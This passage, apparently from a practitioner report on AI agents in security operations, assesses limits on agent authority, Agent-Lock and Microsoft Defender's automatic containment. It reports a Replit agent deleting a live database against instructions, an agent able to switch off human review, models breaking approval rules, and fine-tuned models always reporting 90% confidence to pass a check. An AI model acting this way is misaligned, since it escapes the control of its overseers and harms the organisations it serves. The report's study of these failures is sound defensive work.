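A team could tell the agent to isolate no more than five machines an hour. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow such rules. The researchers gave two models 200 real incidents from one financial-sector SOC and asked for response plans, with and without the SOC's rules in the prompt. The rules required recorded approval before anyone isolated or restored a machine.

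With the rules added, the share of plans that broke them fell from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers don't establish why Claude's share rose, but it stayed high when they repeated the test three times.

A separate rule checker then removed all 466 unapproved actions from the 800 plans. This was inevitable because the checker applied the same rules that defined a violation. Barbieri and colleagues also found that the removals didn't reduce the plans' overlap with what analysts had done. But 431 of the removed actions were restorations, which never appeared in the analysts' records, so removing them could hardly have reduced the overlap. Nobody carried out the plans, and an analyst could still have refused the bad suggestions. The study is therefore better evidence against relying on prompts than for this checker.

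Newer models don't necessarily respect limits better. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September, after tests in which it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue a task without asking permission, and had also become less likely to give up before finishing. That persistence helps an agent get past a failed log search, but could also lead it to work around a refused isolation. These reports are a reason for caution, though neither gives a failure rate.

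Cohen describes how, in July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit ignored an instruction and deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. The agent still had access to the database, and no technical control enforced the freeze. Removing that access would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent decided. An agent also mustn't be able to edit its own limits. Cohen cites a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that let an agent switch off human review in its own settings.

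A limit enforced outside the model can still depend on the model's output. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a SOC in which a model could close an alert only if it gave a confidence score of at least 90% and separate software rated the risk below a set level. The fine-tuned models gave a score of 90% on every answer, so the confidence test never blocked a closure, but the separate risk rating still worked.

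### One isolation request through Agent-Lock

*Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, a paper by Addington presented at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes Agent-Lock, a system that enforces hard limits on what an AI agent can do. It sits between the agent and the tools that carry out its actions, and treats the agent as an untrusted operator. It is mainly meant to prevent outages, such as those caused by an agent cutting off the servers that check everyone's sign-ins.

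Suppose the agent wants to isolate the accountant's laptop because it seems to be contacting an attacker's server. In Addington's design, the request goes through these steps:

1. Before the agent reads the logs, Agent-Lock removes or neutralises text that looks like an instruction and labels each field with its source. Prompt injection may still mislead the agent, so the later checks don't rely on its judgement.
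2. The agent submits a typed request, a form with fixed fields for the action, target, reason, risk level, supporting evidence and rollback plan. Agent-Lock returns an error if the form is invalid.
3. Agent-Lock looks up the laptop in the organisation's asset register, which sorts machines into four tiers. It blocks any disruptive action on Tier 0, the systems that everything else depends on, and treats unlisted machines as Tier 0. The laptop is in a lower tier, so the request continues.
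4. Agent-Lock checks whether the source of the evidence, here the EDR product, has a high enough trust score.
5. It compares the request with change windows, the periods when staff may or may not alter systems, and with approved change tickets. This could stop an agent from mistaking planned maintenance for an attack.
6. It checks the disruption budget, which limits disruptive actions on each machine or account over a period.
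7. It predicts whether the isolation, together with earlier actions, would cut the SOC off from its monitoring tools or sign-in services. If so, it blocks the request.

The verdict is allow, escalate or block. If Agent-Lock allows the request, it sends the isolation command and logs the decision with the version of the rules it used. If it escalates, it pages a person. If it blocks, it returns an error to the agent. These verdicts match the three categories that *The AI SOC's Hardest Year* (Addington, 2026) later advised security leaders to define: actions an agent may take alone, actions that need a person's agreement, and actions that are off limits regardless of the model's confidence.

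The trust score in step 4 changes with experience. After each outcome, Agent-Lock updates a source's score $\tau$ by

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta)\,\tau + \eta\,y$$

where $y$ is 1 if the outcome was good and 0 if it was bad, and $\eta$ sets how fast the score moves. With $\eta = 0.1$, one bad outcome lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.81, and a second lowers it to 0.73. If the threshold were 0.8, the agent could no longer isolate machines on that source's evidence alone. The update works only if someone finds out that an isolation was wrong.

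### What the guarantee covers

Addington proves that no action Agent-Lock allows can disrupt a Tier 0 system, even if an attacker has manipulated one log record. The proof is short because a rule blocks all disruptive actions on Tier 0 systems. The guarantee holds only if the tier labels are correct, the tools do only what the system expects, and the attacker cannot change Agent-Lock or the asset register.

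The labels are the weakest of these. If someone has listed the payroll server as an ordinary machine, the guarantee doesn't protect it. Agent-Lock updates its copy of the register hourly and may reuse a stored answer for another hour, so a newly promoted server could keep its old label for nearly two hours. Treating unlisted machines as Tier 0 is a sensible precaution, but it prevents the agent from isolating an infected laptop that nobody has registered yet.

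Triage Warden's sample settings use machine names instead, for example by protecting any machine whose name contains "-prod-". This is easier to set up, but it would miss a payroll server called "finance7".

The guarantee also doesn't cover ordinary laptops. An agent could wrongly isolate all of them without touching Tier 0, and only the disruption budget and other limits on sequences of actions could prevent that.

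### What the test measured

Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 synthetic cases, running each five times with an agent based on GPT-4. Twenty cases were clear threats, 15 were unusual but harmless events, and ten were adversarial. The other five used spoofed logs that could lead the agent to disrupt its own organisation. Addington created all 50 by adding invented SOC records to data from a public dataset of network traffic.

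| Result | Agent alone | With a format check only | With Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action on clear threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Violations on benign anomalies | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Violations on adversarial and self-disruption cases | 22% | 18% | 0% |

A violation was a destructive or incorrect action that the agent carried out. Agent-Lock refused 6% of valid actions on the clear threats. It added an average delay of 54 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the two to five seconds the model took to answer.

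The 6% could matter more than it appears because a blocked request returns an error to the agent without paging anyone. An intruder could remain active while the SOC assumes the agent is handling the problem. A team could have Agent-Lock escalate a blocked request when the evidence of an attack is strong.

The absence of violations is encouraging, but each group had only 15 cases, each run five times. Runs of the same case are not independent, so 15 clean cases rule out only violation rates above about 18%. If all 75 runs were independent, a clean record would rule out rates above about 4%.

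Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. Each violation rate should be a share of 75 runs, but no whole number of runs gives 14%, 10%, 22% or 18%. When Addington switched off the check on evidence sources, attacks succeeded in eight of the ten adversarial cases. But the unprotected agent's violation rate was 22%, which means it failed in at most a third of adversarial runs, even if every violation came from those runs. An agent with partial protection shouldn't do so much worse than one with none. The direction of the results is plausible, but another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

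The test covered only checks on individual plans. It didn't cover the parts that would limit a repeated mistake: the disruption budgets, the rule that keeps monitoring reachable, and a rule that escalates after more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds. Addington lists tests of long action sequences as future work. To start testing its own limits, a SOC could send 200 false detections to an agent in dry-run mode, which Triage Warden offers, and count how many isolations the limits would have allowed.

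An agent that took three medium-risk actions a minute would never trip the 60-second rule, and could take 180 in an hour. The rule might not count isolations at all, because it counts only medium-risk actions and Addington's sample isolation request has a risk level of "high". The agent also fills in the risk level itself. Assigning risk by type of action, as Triage Warden does, and adding an hourly cap on isolations would close these gaps.

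## Microsoft Defender's attack disruption: automatic containment on combined signals

Addington tested Agent-Lock only on synthetic cases. Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's security product Defender, has been containing attacks on customers' real networks without human approval since November 2022. It can cut off a laptop or suspend an account during an intrusion, but it leaves the investigation and clean-up to the SOC.

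In October 2023, Microsoft added an action that stops a compromised account from reaching other devices, and described it as on by default. A SOC that has kept that default lets software act independently, so it would belong with the 14% in Darktrace's survey, even if its managers believe every action needs approval.

### From alerts to containment

According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender first joins alerts from devices, identities, email and cloud applications into one incident, then identifies the devices and accounts that the attacker controls, and finally contains them. In the accountant's case, Defender would join the foreign sign-in and the unknown program on her laptop into one incident, and could then isolate the laptop and disable the account.

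Microsoft has published a timeline of one such incident at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. Sometime between 08:30 and 09:22, an employee opened a malicious file that used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Two detection engines raised alerts in the same second |
| 09:25:02 | Defender selected isolation as the response |
| 09:25:16 | Defender started the isolation playbook |
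| 09:25:28 | Defender finished isolating the device |

The whole response took 128 seconds, including 102 for Defender to reach its decision. Kohgadai's respondents take a median of 23 minutes just to pick up an alert, which would have given the intruder more than ten times as long. However, the 128 seconds start at the first alert. The employee had opened the file at least a minute and perhaps almost an hour before that, and automatic containment can't shorten that delay.

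### What combining signals adds

A unified signal is evidence from devices, identities, email and cloud services, combined into one account of an incident before any other step. Combining the evidence helps because real attacks are rare, so even a good warning sign appears mostly in harmless activity.

Suppose one suspicious case in 1,000 is a real attack. Suppose also that each warning sign appears in 40% of attacks and 2% of harmless cases, which makes it 20 times likelier under attack. If the signs are independent of one another, the probability $P$ of an attack after $k$ of them follows from

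$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{1}{999} \times 20^{k}$$

The table applies this to 100,000 cases, of which 100 are attacks.

| Signs present | Attacks that show them | Harmless cases that show them | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 1,998 | 2% |
| Two | 16 | 40 | 29% |
| Three | 6.4 | 0.8 | 89% |

One sign would justify little more than looking further. Three would justify isolating most laptops. A fourth would raise the probability to 99.4%, and it would take six to reach 99.99%.

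As the second column shows, only about six attacks in 100 have all three signs, so software that waited for all three would rarely contain anything by mistake but would miss the other 94. A real product weighs many more signs and doesn't need the same three every time, but it still has to balance missed attacks against mistaken containments. A SOC should therefore ask a vendor how often its product makes each error.

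Microsoft argues that critical systems have less unusual but harmless activity, so a detection there more often reflects a real threat. If a sign appeared in only 0.2% of harmless cases on such a system, it would be 200 times as likely during an attack as in a harmless case, and a single sign would indicate a 17% chance of an attack instead of 2%.

trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), a practitioner's analysis, gives an example of what one source can't settle. An intruder moving between machines on a stolen account can look much like a developer with three remote sessions open. The article argues that endpoint data alone can't separate them with 99% confidence, but that adding identity, email and cloud data can.

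### When signals overlap or go missing

The calculation overstates the probability of an attack if several signs have the same cause. If the accountant goes on holiday, she may sign in from a foreign country, on an unfamiliar tablet and at an unusual hour. Software that treated these as three independent signs would put the probability of an attack at 89%. But once the country is known, the tablet and the hour might each be only twice as likely in an attack as in a legitimate sign-in, which would make the correct probability about 7%. If they added no information, the probability would stay at 2%, the figure for the foreign country alone.

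An unknown program on her office laptop is much better evidence, because a holiday wouldn't explain it. So data from a new source is usually more useful than another alert from the same source.

The QNET incident had a similar overlap. Microsoft calls the two engines independent, but both responded to activity on one device in the same second, so their evidence wasn't necessarily separate. Microsoft's account also mentions no alerts from identity or email systems, which makes the incident a better example of fast isolation than of the value of combining sources.

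Missing data can make the estimate too high or too low. If the SOC hasn't connected its email system, for example, a real attack may show only two signs instead of three. The estimate then stays at 29%, and an agent with a higher threshold doesn't act.

An agent may also treat a missing alert as evidence of safety when no sensor was there to raise one. Suppose an endpoint sensor alerts on 90% of attacks and 2% of harmless cases. If two other signs are present and the sensor raises no alert, the probability of an attack falls from 29% to 4%. But if the sensor was never installed on that device, the probability should stay at 29%.

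The missing record may instead be one that would explain the activity. An administrator doing planned maintenance could trigger all three signs and raise the estimated probability of an attack to 89%. If an approved change ticket is 50 times likelier when the activity is harmless, finding one lowers the estimate to 14%. An agent that can't search the ticketing system would keep its estimate at 89% and might isolate the administrator's machine. Its reasoning would be correct given its data, and an approver who saw the same data might find its explanation convincing.

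This is why Hawkins's advice to unify security data before automating anything makes sense. Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026) describes the same danger, in which an agent working from incomplete data draws a false conclusion and takes an action nobody intended. According to Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), 84% of 100 security leaders said their tools couldn't access all their log data for investigations, and 57% didn't trust agents because they might act on incomplete data.

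Strike48 sells AI agents together with software for searching logs, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. Even one unreachable archive of unimportant logs would count toward the 84%. A more informative result is that 65% had seen at least one investigation stall because their tools couldn't reach the data. Neither figure measures how often missing data led to a wrong verdict.

Defender depends on coverage in the same way. Microsoft explains that a detection that uses data from one of its products works only if the customer has deployed that product. The customer also needs the right product to carry out the response. An organisation without Defender's endpoint software can't use Defender to contain a device, however clear the evidence is.

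Microsoft's remedy is to deploy more Microsoft products, while Strike48 offers to search data wherever a company already keeps it. Neither approach is better by this calculation, because the value of an added source depends on whether it could reveal something the existing ones can't.

### Containing a device and isolating it

Microsoft uses "contain" more narrowly than most of the industry, for blocks that other machines enforce. Defender has four main actions.

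| Action | What enforces it | What it leaves working | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Other devices running Defender refuse traffic to and from it | Its connections to devices without Defender | An analyst releases it |
| Isolate device | Defender's software on the device cuts its network connections | Its link to Defender, plus any exceptions the customer has set | It expires, or an analyst ends it |
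| Contain user | Devices running Defender block certain remote connections from the account | The account itself, which stays enabled in the sign-in service | It expires within five days, or an administrator undoes it |
| Disable user | The directory or sign-in service suspends the account | Nothing that needs a new sign-in | An analyst re-enables it |

The distinction matters most when the compromised device is away from the office or has no security software. According to trackr.live, containing a laptop in a café achieves little because no devices around it run Defender, but isolating it works. An unmanaged device can't isolate itself, but the machines around it can block communication with it. Raviv Tamir, then a Microsoft vice president responsible for the product, called this "reverse isolation" in TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365* (2023).

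Neither is always immediate. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, details of a newly contained device can take up to five minutes to reach other devices. If a device is offline when Defender tries to isolate it, Defender keeps trying for three days.

For accounts, too, the right action depends on what the intruder is doing. Containing the accountant's account would stop an intruder from using it to reach other office machines, but probably not from reading her cloud email, because the account still works. Disabling the account stops both but also locks her out.

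### Exclusions, critical systems and undo

Customers can exempt particular accounts, IP addresses and groups of devices from automated responses. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this because it weakens protection. Exempting a group of devices also affects other automated investigation and response. To opt out completely, a customer has to open a support case and give a reason.

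Attack disruption acts without approval even at the "semi" automation level, according to Microsoft's configuration guide. Administrators can choose "full", "semi" or "no automated response" for each group of devices, and the descriptions of the "semi" levels mention requiring approval. A manager who chose "require approval for all folders" could therefore wrongly conclude that a person would approve each containment. The team should record the actual behaviour in its list of grants.

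trackr.live recommends that the business, not the SOC alone, decide which machines to exempt, such as a trading-floor workstation or a tablet in an operating theatre. An intruder on an exempt machine meets no automatic response, however, so alerts from it should page someone at once.

In early 2023, according to TechRepublic, Defender did not act automatically on key systems, because mistakenly isolating one could disrupt the business as badly as an attack. Defender can now contain a domain controller, a server that checks sign-ins for a whole organisation, by blocking only certain ports and directions of traffic. It can do the same for the servers that assign and look up network addresses. Full automatic isolation applies only to employees' workstations.

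Agent-Lock instead blocks every disruptive action on its most critical systems. That is safer if the alarm is false, but it lets an intruder keep using a compromised domain controller until a person responds. Microsoft's smaller action is a reasonable compromise if the customer has labelled its systems correctly. trackr.live warns that a critical machine without the right label might be fully isolated as if it were an ordinary workstation. A wrong entry in Agent-Lock's asset register creates much the same problem.

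Security teams also need to prepare for undoing an action. Only someone with the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Microsoft's sign-in service, can undo the containment of a user, so a SOC needs a way for its on-call staff to obtain that role at night. Microsoft also warns that some devices that use web proxies may not recover from isolation. It adds that a device behind a full VPN tunnel loses its link to Defender once isolated, so a release command might never reach it. Microsoft provides a script for releasing some unresponsive Windows devices, but the team should try it on a test laptop first.

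Microsoft advises analysts to finish investigating before they release a device, because an intruder who is still present could resume the attack. A company's own software can also lift a restriction too soon. For example, a script that regularly re-enables every current employee's account could reactivate one that Defender disabled a few minutes earlier.

### How Microsoft widened the system's authority

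At first, Defender acted only against business email compromise, in which criminals use a hijacked mailbox to request payments, and ransomware run by human operators. Microsoft then added actions gradually. The dates in the table come from Microsoft's release notes and its 2023 announcement. "Preview" means that customers can use a feature before Microsoft considers it finished.

| Date | Change |
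|---|---|
| November 2022 | Microsoft introduces attack disruption |
| October 2023 | Containment of user accounts enters preview for customers who have only the endpoint product |
| November 2025 | Predictive shielding enters preview |
| March 2026 | Containment of users at risk, one part of predictive shielding, leaves preview |
| May 2026 | Automatic isolation of devices enters preview |

Microsoft says it runs new detectors in audit mode before releasing them gradually, which resembles Hawkins's rule of extending trust one decision class at a time. Audit mode is a shadow trial with far more cases than any single SOC could collect. But Microsoft, not the SOC, judges the results and decides when to promote a detector.

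Some customers want more control over what Defender does automatically. On Microsoft's community forum, a user named mtcsb asked how to disable all automated actions in Defender's identity product or exempt users in bulk. The only reply came from another user, who sympathised but said that attack disruption had seldom triggered and had always been justified when it did.

A SOC could run its own trial by opting out of automatic containment for a few months. It would still receive the alerts and could check whether each containment would have been right. But it would go without that protection during the trial, and might see too few cases to learn much.

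### Containing accounts before anyone misuses them

Predictive shielding restricts devices and accounts that an attacker hasn't used yet. According to Microsoft, Defender combines data on the attack so far with a map of the organisation's accounts, permissions and weaknesses to predict where the attacker will go next, then applies temporary restrictions there.

Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a large educational institution with at least 2,000 devices. The intruder already had an administrator's account and was working from a device that Defender didn't manage. Microsoft never learned how the intruder got in. On the second day, Defender contained five accounts and blocked thousands of attempts to reach other machines.

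The intruder still had other privileged accounts and returned on the fifth day, using Group Policy, a Windows feature that lets administrators send settings to many computers, to switch off Defender's protections. Defender temporarily stopped new policies from reaching devices at risk, which protected about 85% of devices from the change. About ten minutes later, the intruder tried to distribute ransomware through Group Policy. Microsoft reports that no machine was encrypted this way.

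The intruder also sent ransomware directly to machines over the network and encrypted some of them. Microsoft says Defender fully protected about 97% of the devices that the intruder tried to encrypt, but doesn't say how many devices the intruder targeted. It also says 700 devices received the policy restriction. If the intruder targeted exactly those 700, about 21 were encrypted.

The case is good evidence that automatic containment can slow an attack, but it also shows that people still have much to do. The first alerts came on day one and the ransomware on day five, and Microsoft doesn't describe what the institution's staff did in between. Containing five accounts gave staff about three days to find the other compromised accounts, but the intruder still had enough of them to attack.

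Microsoft describes a second case, an intrusion at a public-sector organisation in June 2025. The intruder copied the directory's stored credentials within a day and could switch to another account each time Defender contained one. Partway through the attack, Microsoft turned on predictive shielding, and Defender began to contain accounts whose credentials had probably leaked, including a powerful administrator's account that nobody had misused yet. The attack ended on 28 July.

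Microsoft credits the new feature, which is plausible, but a before-and-after comparison within one attack can't rule out other causes, such as the organisation's own clean-up or the intruder running out of useful credentials.

Containments based on predictions are also harder to score than ordinary ones. An investigator can check an isolated laptop for malware, but when Defender contains an account because its password has probably leaked, the containment may prevent the misuse that would have shown it was needed. A team could count the action as correct if the password had leaked, but a leak doesn't show that anyone would have used the password.

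The restrictions are milder to allow for this uncertainty. When predictive shielding contains a user, it blocks new sessions but doesn't end existing ones. An administrator already working on a server could carry on but might be unable to connect to another.

### Fixed controls first, agents second

Microsoft's *The agentic SOC*, a 2026 post on the future of security operations, places attack disruption in the lower of two layers. Microsoft describes this layer as a deterministic, policy-bound system that blocks known attack patterns without deliberation. Language-model agents work in the upper layer, where they gather evidence, coordinate investigations and recommend improvements. Microsoft considers the lower layer a prerequisite for running the agents safely.

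According to Microsoft's documentation, attack disruption uses neural networks, decision trees, models of how assets connect, and small language models, so "deterministic" here doesn't mean a simple list of rules. Such models can give the same answer whenever they receive the same data, but a reviewer can't read them in advance like a playbook. Microsoft also keeps re-evaluating its detectors, so the answer may change later. The short list of actions and the limits on each are fixed. The system therefore resembles automatic card-fraud scoring more than a scripted playbook.

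Fast automatic containment that runs before an agent acts can be a reason to give the agent less authority. Once the lower layer has isolated the accountant's laptop and disabled her account, the intruder can do much less while the agent waits for approval of any further step. The extra damage in the earlier example might fall from £10,000 to £500. If a mistaken action still costs £200, the threshold for letting the agent act alone would rise from 2% to 29%.

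Automatic containment also leaves the agent with harder cases. Suppose 50 of 100 suspicious incidents are real attacks, and the lower layer correctly contains 40 of them. The agent gets the other 60 incidents, of which only 10 are attacks. The share of real attacks has fallen from 50% to 17%, so if the agent contains incidents too readily, a larger share of its containments will be wrong. If it contained everything, it would be wrong in 50 of 60 cases instead of 50 of 100.

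For the same reason, a SOC can't use the lower layer's track record to justify giving an agent the same powers. In the last stage of Microsoft's plan, specialised agents isolate devices and contain accounts themselves. These agents would make different decisions with different software, so they would need their own track record.

An agent is also exposed to prompt injection. Short lists of permitted actions limit the damage in either layer, but they don't remove the risk of manipulation. Researchers have turned attack disruption against the domain it was protecting.

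Microsoft has an interest in telling customers to buy its platform before they deploy agents, but the argument doesn't depend on Microsoft's product. A SOC could use any well-tested containment tool for urgent, familiar attacks and let an agent investigate the rest.

### Whether Defender is right 99% or 99.99% of the time

In *The agentic SOC*, Microsoft says Defender disrupts attacks such as ransomware in three minutes on average and contains tens of thousands of attacks a month, with a "99.99% confidence rating". Its post about device isolation gives a threshold of 99% precision (the share of positive verdicts that are correct). Partyka (2024) gave an earlier figure of "99%+ confidence" in *Defender XDR Automatic Attack Disruption*, a presentation on the product.

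If both numbers measured how often a containment is correct, the difference between them would be large. Microsoft doesn't publish the number of individual actions, so the table uses two invented monthly totals. The larger total allows for attacks that involve several actions. At the educational institution, for example, Defender acted against five accounts in the first round and more than a dozen accounts or devices in the second.

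| Share correct | Wrong actions in 30,000 | Wrong actions in 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 3 | 30 |

Microsoft's documentation defines confidence as a detector's precision, measured by signal-to-noise ratio, and states that Defender keeps it at "99% or higher" for containment, based on real production data. *The agentic SOC* links to that explanation but doesn't explain its own figure of 99.99%. Both figures could be true if 99% is the minimum for any detector and 99.99% is the average across all of them, but Microsoft doesn't say whether this is the case.

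Even with a precise detector, Defender may contain the wrong machine or account. It might correctly recognise an attack on the accountant but also disable a colleague's account because the two shared an address. The SOC needs to know what share of the contained devices and accounts were really compromised, and neither figure clearly measures that.

The share will also vary between organisations. A precision of 99% means 99 correct verdicts for every wrong one. If a software company's harmless activity triggers the detector ten times as often as average, and attacks are as common there as elsewhere, the company will get 99 correct verdicts for every ten wrong ones, a precision of about 91%. trackr.live likewise treats the 99% as a target for detectors, not a promise about any one customer's network.

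Microsoft itself does much of the checking for false verdicts, using a combination of its models' output, correlation across its products and classification by its experts. This is sensible, but false verdicts that nobody reports or investigates could still be counted as correct.

Nobody outside Microsoft appears to have measured either figure, and trackr.live found no published false-positive rates for the system as a whole. An ordinary customer couldn't check the higher figure, because showing at 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 consecutive correct containments, compared with about 300 for an error rate below 1%. Microsoft could let an independent auditor examine a random sample of past containments, including ones that no customer complained about.

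Microsoft also doesn't say when the three minutes in its speed claim begin. At QNET, the time was measured from the first alert. In an older case that trackr.live cites, Defender blocked the Akira ransomware group about 30 minutes into the attack. Both accounts could be accurate, but the three-minute average shouldn't be compared with CrowdStrike's 29-minute breakout time, which starts when the intruder first gets in.

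The claims about prevented damage have a similar problem. According to Microsoft's internal data in 2023, attack disruption saved 91% of targeted devices from encryption. The 97% in the later case comes from a single incident, so the two figures don't show an improvement. Neither measures how many attacks Defender failed to recognise.

A SOC can at least check how accurate automatic containment has been in its own organisation, because Defender lists the containments in a searchable table. Microsoft's sample queries for the table look back 30 days, so a SOC that wants a year's record should save the results every month. An analyst could then review every containment, including those that nobody disputed. If a year had 20 containments and all were correct, the SOC could rule out only error rates above about 14%. For any that were wrong, the analyst could find out which safeguards had failed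 and how long the affected employee had waited to get back to work.

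## When automatic containment hits legitimate accounts

Reviewing past containments shows a SOC how Defender responds to intruders who are trying to avoid it, but some intruders might want to trigger containment. In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (2026), Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, describes an attacker who provokes automatic containment so that the defensive system locks an organisation out of its own network. Enriquez carried out this attack successfully on a test network.

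### Eighteen accounts out of eighteen

The test network had 18 users and was hybrid, which usually means that a company's own directory is linked to cloud services. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Enriquez staged hostile activity that Defender classified with high confidence as an attack. Defender then disabled all 18 accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory software for company networks. These included the domain administrator's account, which controls the directory's other accounts and machines, and the domain became inaccessible.

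A higher confidence threshold might not have prevented this. Enriquez really was attacking the network, so Defender's verdict was arguably correct and could count as a success in a precision measure like Microsoft's 99%. The harm came from the combined effect of 18 actions. Enriquez argues that systems like Defender apply thresholds without consistently accounting for how their actions affect the whole organisation. He recommends governance controls, safeguards that depend on an account's privileges, and system-wide constraints. These categories are broad, so a SOC would still have to set the specific limits.

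The test in one laboratory domain shows that this can happen, but it provides almost no evidence of how often it does. Even for an identical setup, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, at 95% confidence. The 18 accounts count as one attempt because they were all part of the same test. The result also provides no evidence of how often criminals would try this. Defender may have an internal limit that the test, with only 18 accounts, never reached. Even in a company with 5,000 employees, though, an attacker would need to lock out only the few people who could undo the damage.

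Enriquez also describes a real incident from spring 2025. An employee entered a password on a phishing site, and within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise Defender had done this and thought an intruder was spreading through the network, so they started an emergency escalation that reached the security leadership.

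The containment was right, but it still caused a false emergency. Microsoft marks such incidents with an "Attack Disruption" tag and a yellow banner, and can send email notifications. A SOC that leaves the feature on should make sure its night shift knows what the tag means.

### Would Microsoft's exclusions have prevented it?

Microsoft told CSO Online it had no comment on the paper. It advises customers to keep attack disruption on, because opting out "materially increases risk" and even a few extra minutes can help an intruder. It recommends excluding particular users, devices or addresses where necessary, and says customers can reverse automated responses at any time.

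Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at SANS, largely agrees that the feature is useful, especially for understaffed security teams. But he warns that if it isn't configured, attackers can use it to disrupt administrators' accounts and delay the response. Understaffed teams may also be the least likely to find time to configure it.

Excluding the domain administrator's account would probably have let the administrator restore access for the other 17 people locked out in Enriquez's test. According to Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions*, attack disruption doesn't disable excluded accounts, and customers could use exclusions to protect sensitive ones. If the feature works as documented, the administrator's account wasn't excluded.

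However, customers have to add accounts to the exclusion list themselves, and Microsoft names none that are exempt by default. A team that follows Microsoft's general advice against exclusions could therefore leave its domain administrator's account unprotected from automatic containment. The exclusion also doesn't apply to custom detections, which are rules a customer writes, so a custom rule that disables accounts can still disable the administrator's.

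Expel, which sells managed detection and response, handles this differently. It documents a feature that automatically disables accounts, except those of administrators and anyone else with a privileged role. This exemption would need no setup and would leave administrators able to restore accounts disabled by mistake, but an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account keeps it until a person acts.

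Palo Alto Networks' *Manage automation exclusion policies* describes a list of critical users and other assets that automated commands can't act on. Anyone with write access to the list can turn a policy off, so the SOC has to guard that access as carefully as it guards the accounts.

### Who can still undo the action

Microsoft says customers can reverse any action, but someone must be able to sign in to do so. According to a reply in the Microsoft forum discussion *AIR (Automated Investigation and Response) disables user in Active Directory*, an administrator reverses an action by clicking "Undo" in the Defender portal. But if an account is synchronised between Active Directory and the cloud, attack disruption disables it in both places. If all of a company's administrators use synchronised accounts, attack disruption could therefore lock them out of the directory and the portal at the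 same time.

An administrator with a separate, cloud-only account might still be able to sign in. By default, Microsoft carries out these actions in Active Directory through the domain controller's own system account, so undoing them may not require a working domain administrator account. If so, restoring a domain like Enriquez's could take a few clicks. A team should test this before relying on it, and should also exclude the cloud-only account from attack disruption, which can disable cloud-only accounts too.

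Wrongly disabled accounts can cost much more when no administrator is able to restore them. Suppose Defender wrongly disables 17 of 18 accounts, leaving only the administrator's, and each locked-out person costs £50 an hour. If the administrator restores one account every five minutes, the lockouts cost about £640 in total. If Defender also disables the administrator's account and recovery takes eight hours, they cost £7,200, about £6,560 more. If a second administrator were available, disabling the first administrator's account would add only £75.

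The earlier formula, $D/(D+L)$, gives the probability of a real compromise above which the agent should disable the administrator's account. With the extra damage from waiting, $L$, at £10,000, this threshold is 0.7% when a colleague can undo a mistake, but about 40% when nobody can. Because the threshold differs even when the account and the evidence are the same, "disabling an administrator" is too broad a decision class. The grant also has to specify who must still be able to reverse the action.

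Zeltser's action classes don't capture the risk of disabling the last administrator's account. Disabling any account counts as a write because the agent could enable it again, but if the last administrator is locked out, nobody may be able to sign in and tell the agent to do that. His separate question about reversibility, whether the team can undo an action faster than the damage spreads, does cover this risk.

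Waiting also costs more when an intruder has an administrator's account, so the calculation doesn't mean that an agent should exempt those accounts from containment. If $L$ were £100,000, the threshold would fall from 40% to about 6%, even with nobody available to undo a mistake.

*BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on autonomous cyber defence, discusses an awkward case in which an intruder has stolen the credential that the organisation uses to recover its domain. Services and scheduled tasks across the network also store the credential's password. Lifting a restriction on the credential too early lets the intruder back in, but the harm to the organisation grows the longer the restriction stays in place. The paper concludes that the agent should recognise the limit of what it can do alone and give a person enough context to finish the work.

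Even a single machine can depend on the account an attacker has taken. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), researchers let defending agents remove user accounts in a simulated network. The simulated attacker mostly took over the root account, which has full control of a machine. Removing that account broke the machine, so the researchers had to drop the action.

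### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

Mass lockouts can happen without an attacker. In April 2025, Microsoft's false alerts about leaked credentials led to lockouts at many organisations that used Entra ID, its cloud sign-in service.

Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* quotes Microsoft's explanation. On Friday 18 April, Microsoft discovered that it had been logging some short-lived refresh tokens, which keep users signed in, when it should have logged only their metadata. The alerts followed when Microsoft invalidated those tokens.

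Microsoft's notice dates the alerts to between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April. But Office 365 for IT Pros published an audit log showing that a component called MACE Credential Revocation forced the publication's author to sign in again at 05:01 UTC on Saturday 19 April, about a minute after the component appeared in the author's system. The notice may give the wrong day, or there may have been more than one batch. Administrators elsewhere at first blamed the component's rollout for the lockouts.

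Customers' own rules probably caused at least some of the lockouts. TechRadar reports that one user received an error code for a conditional access policy, a rule an organisation sets for who may sign in and under what conditions. Such a rule can block a user automatically when Microsoft reports a leaked credential, so it would have worked as designed even though the alert was false.

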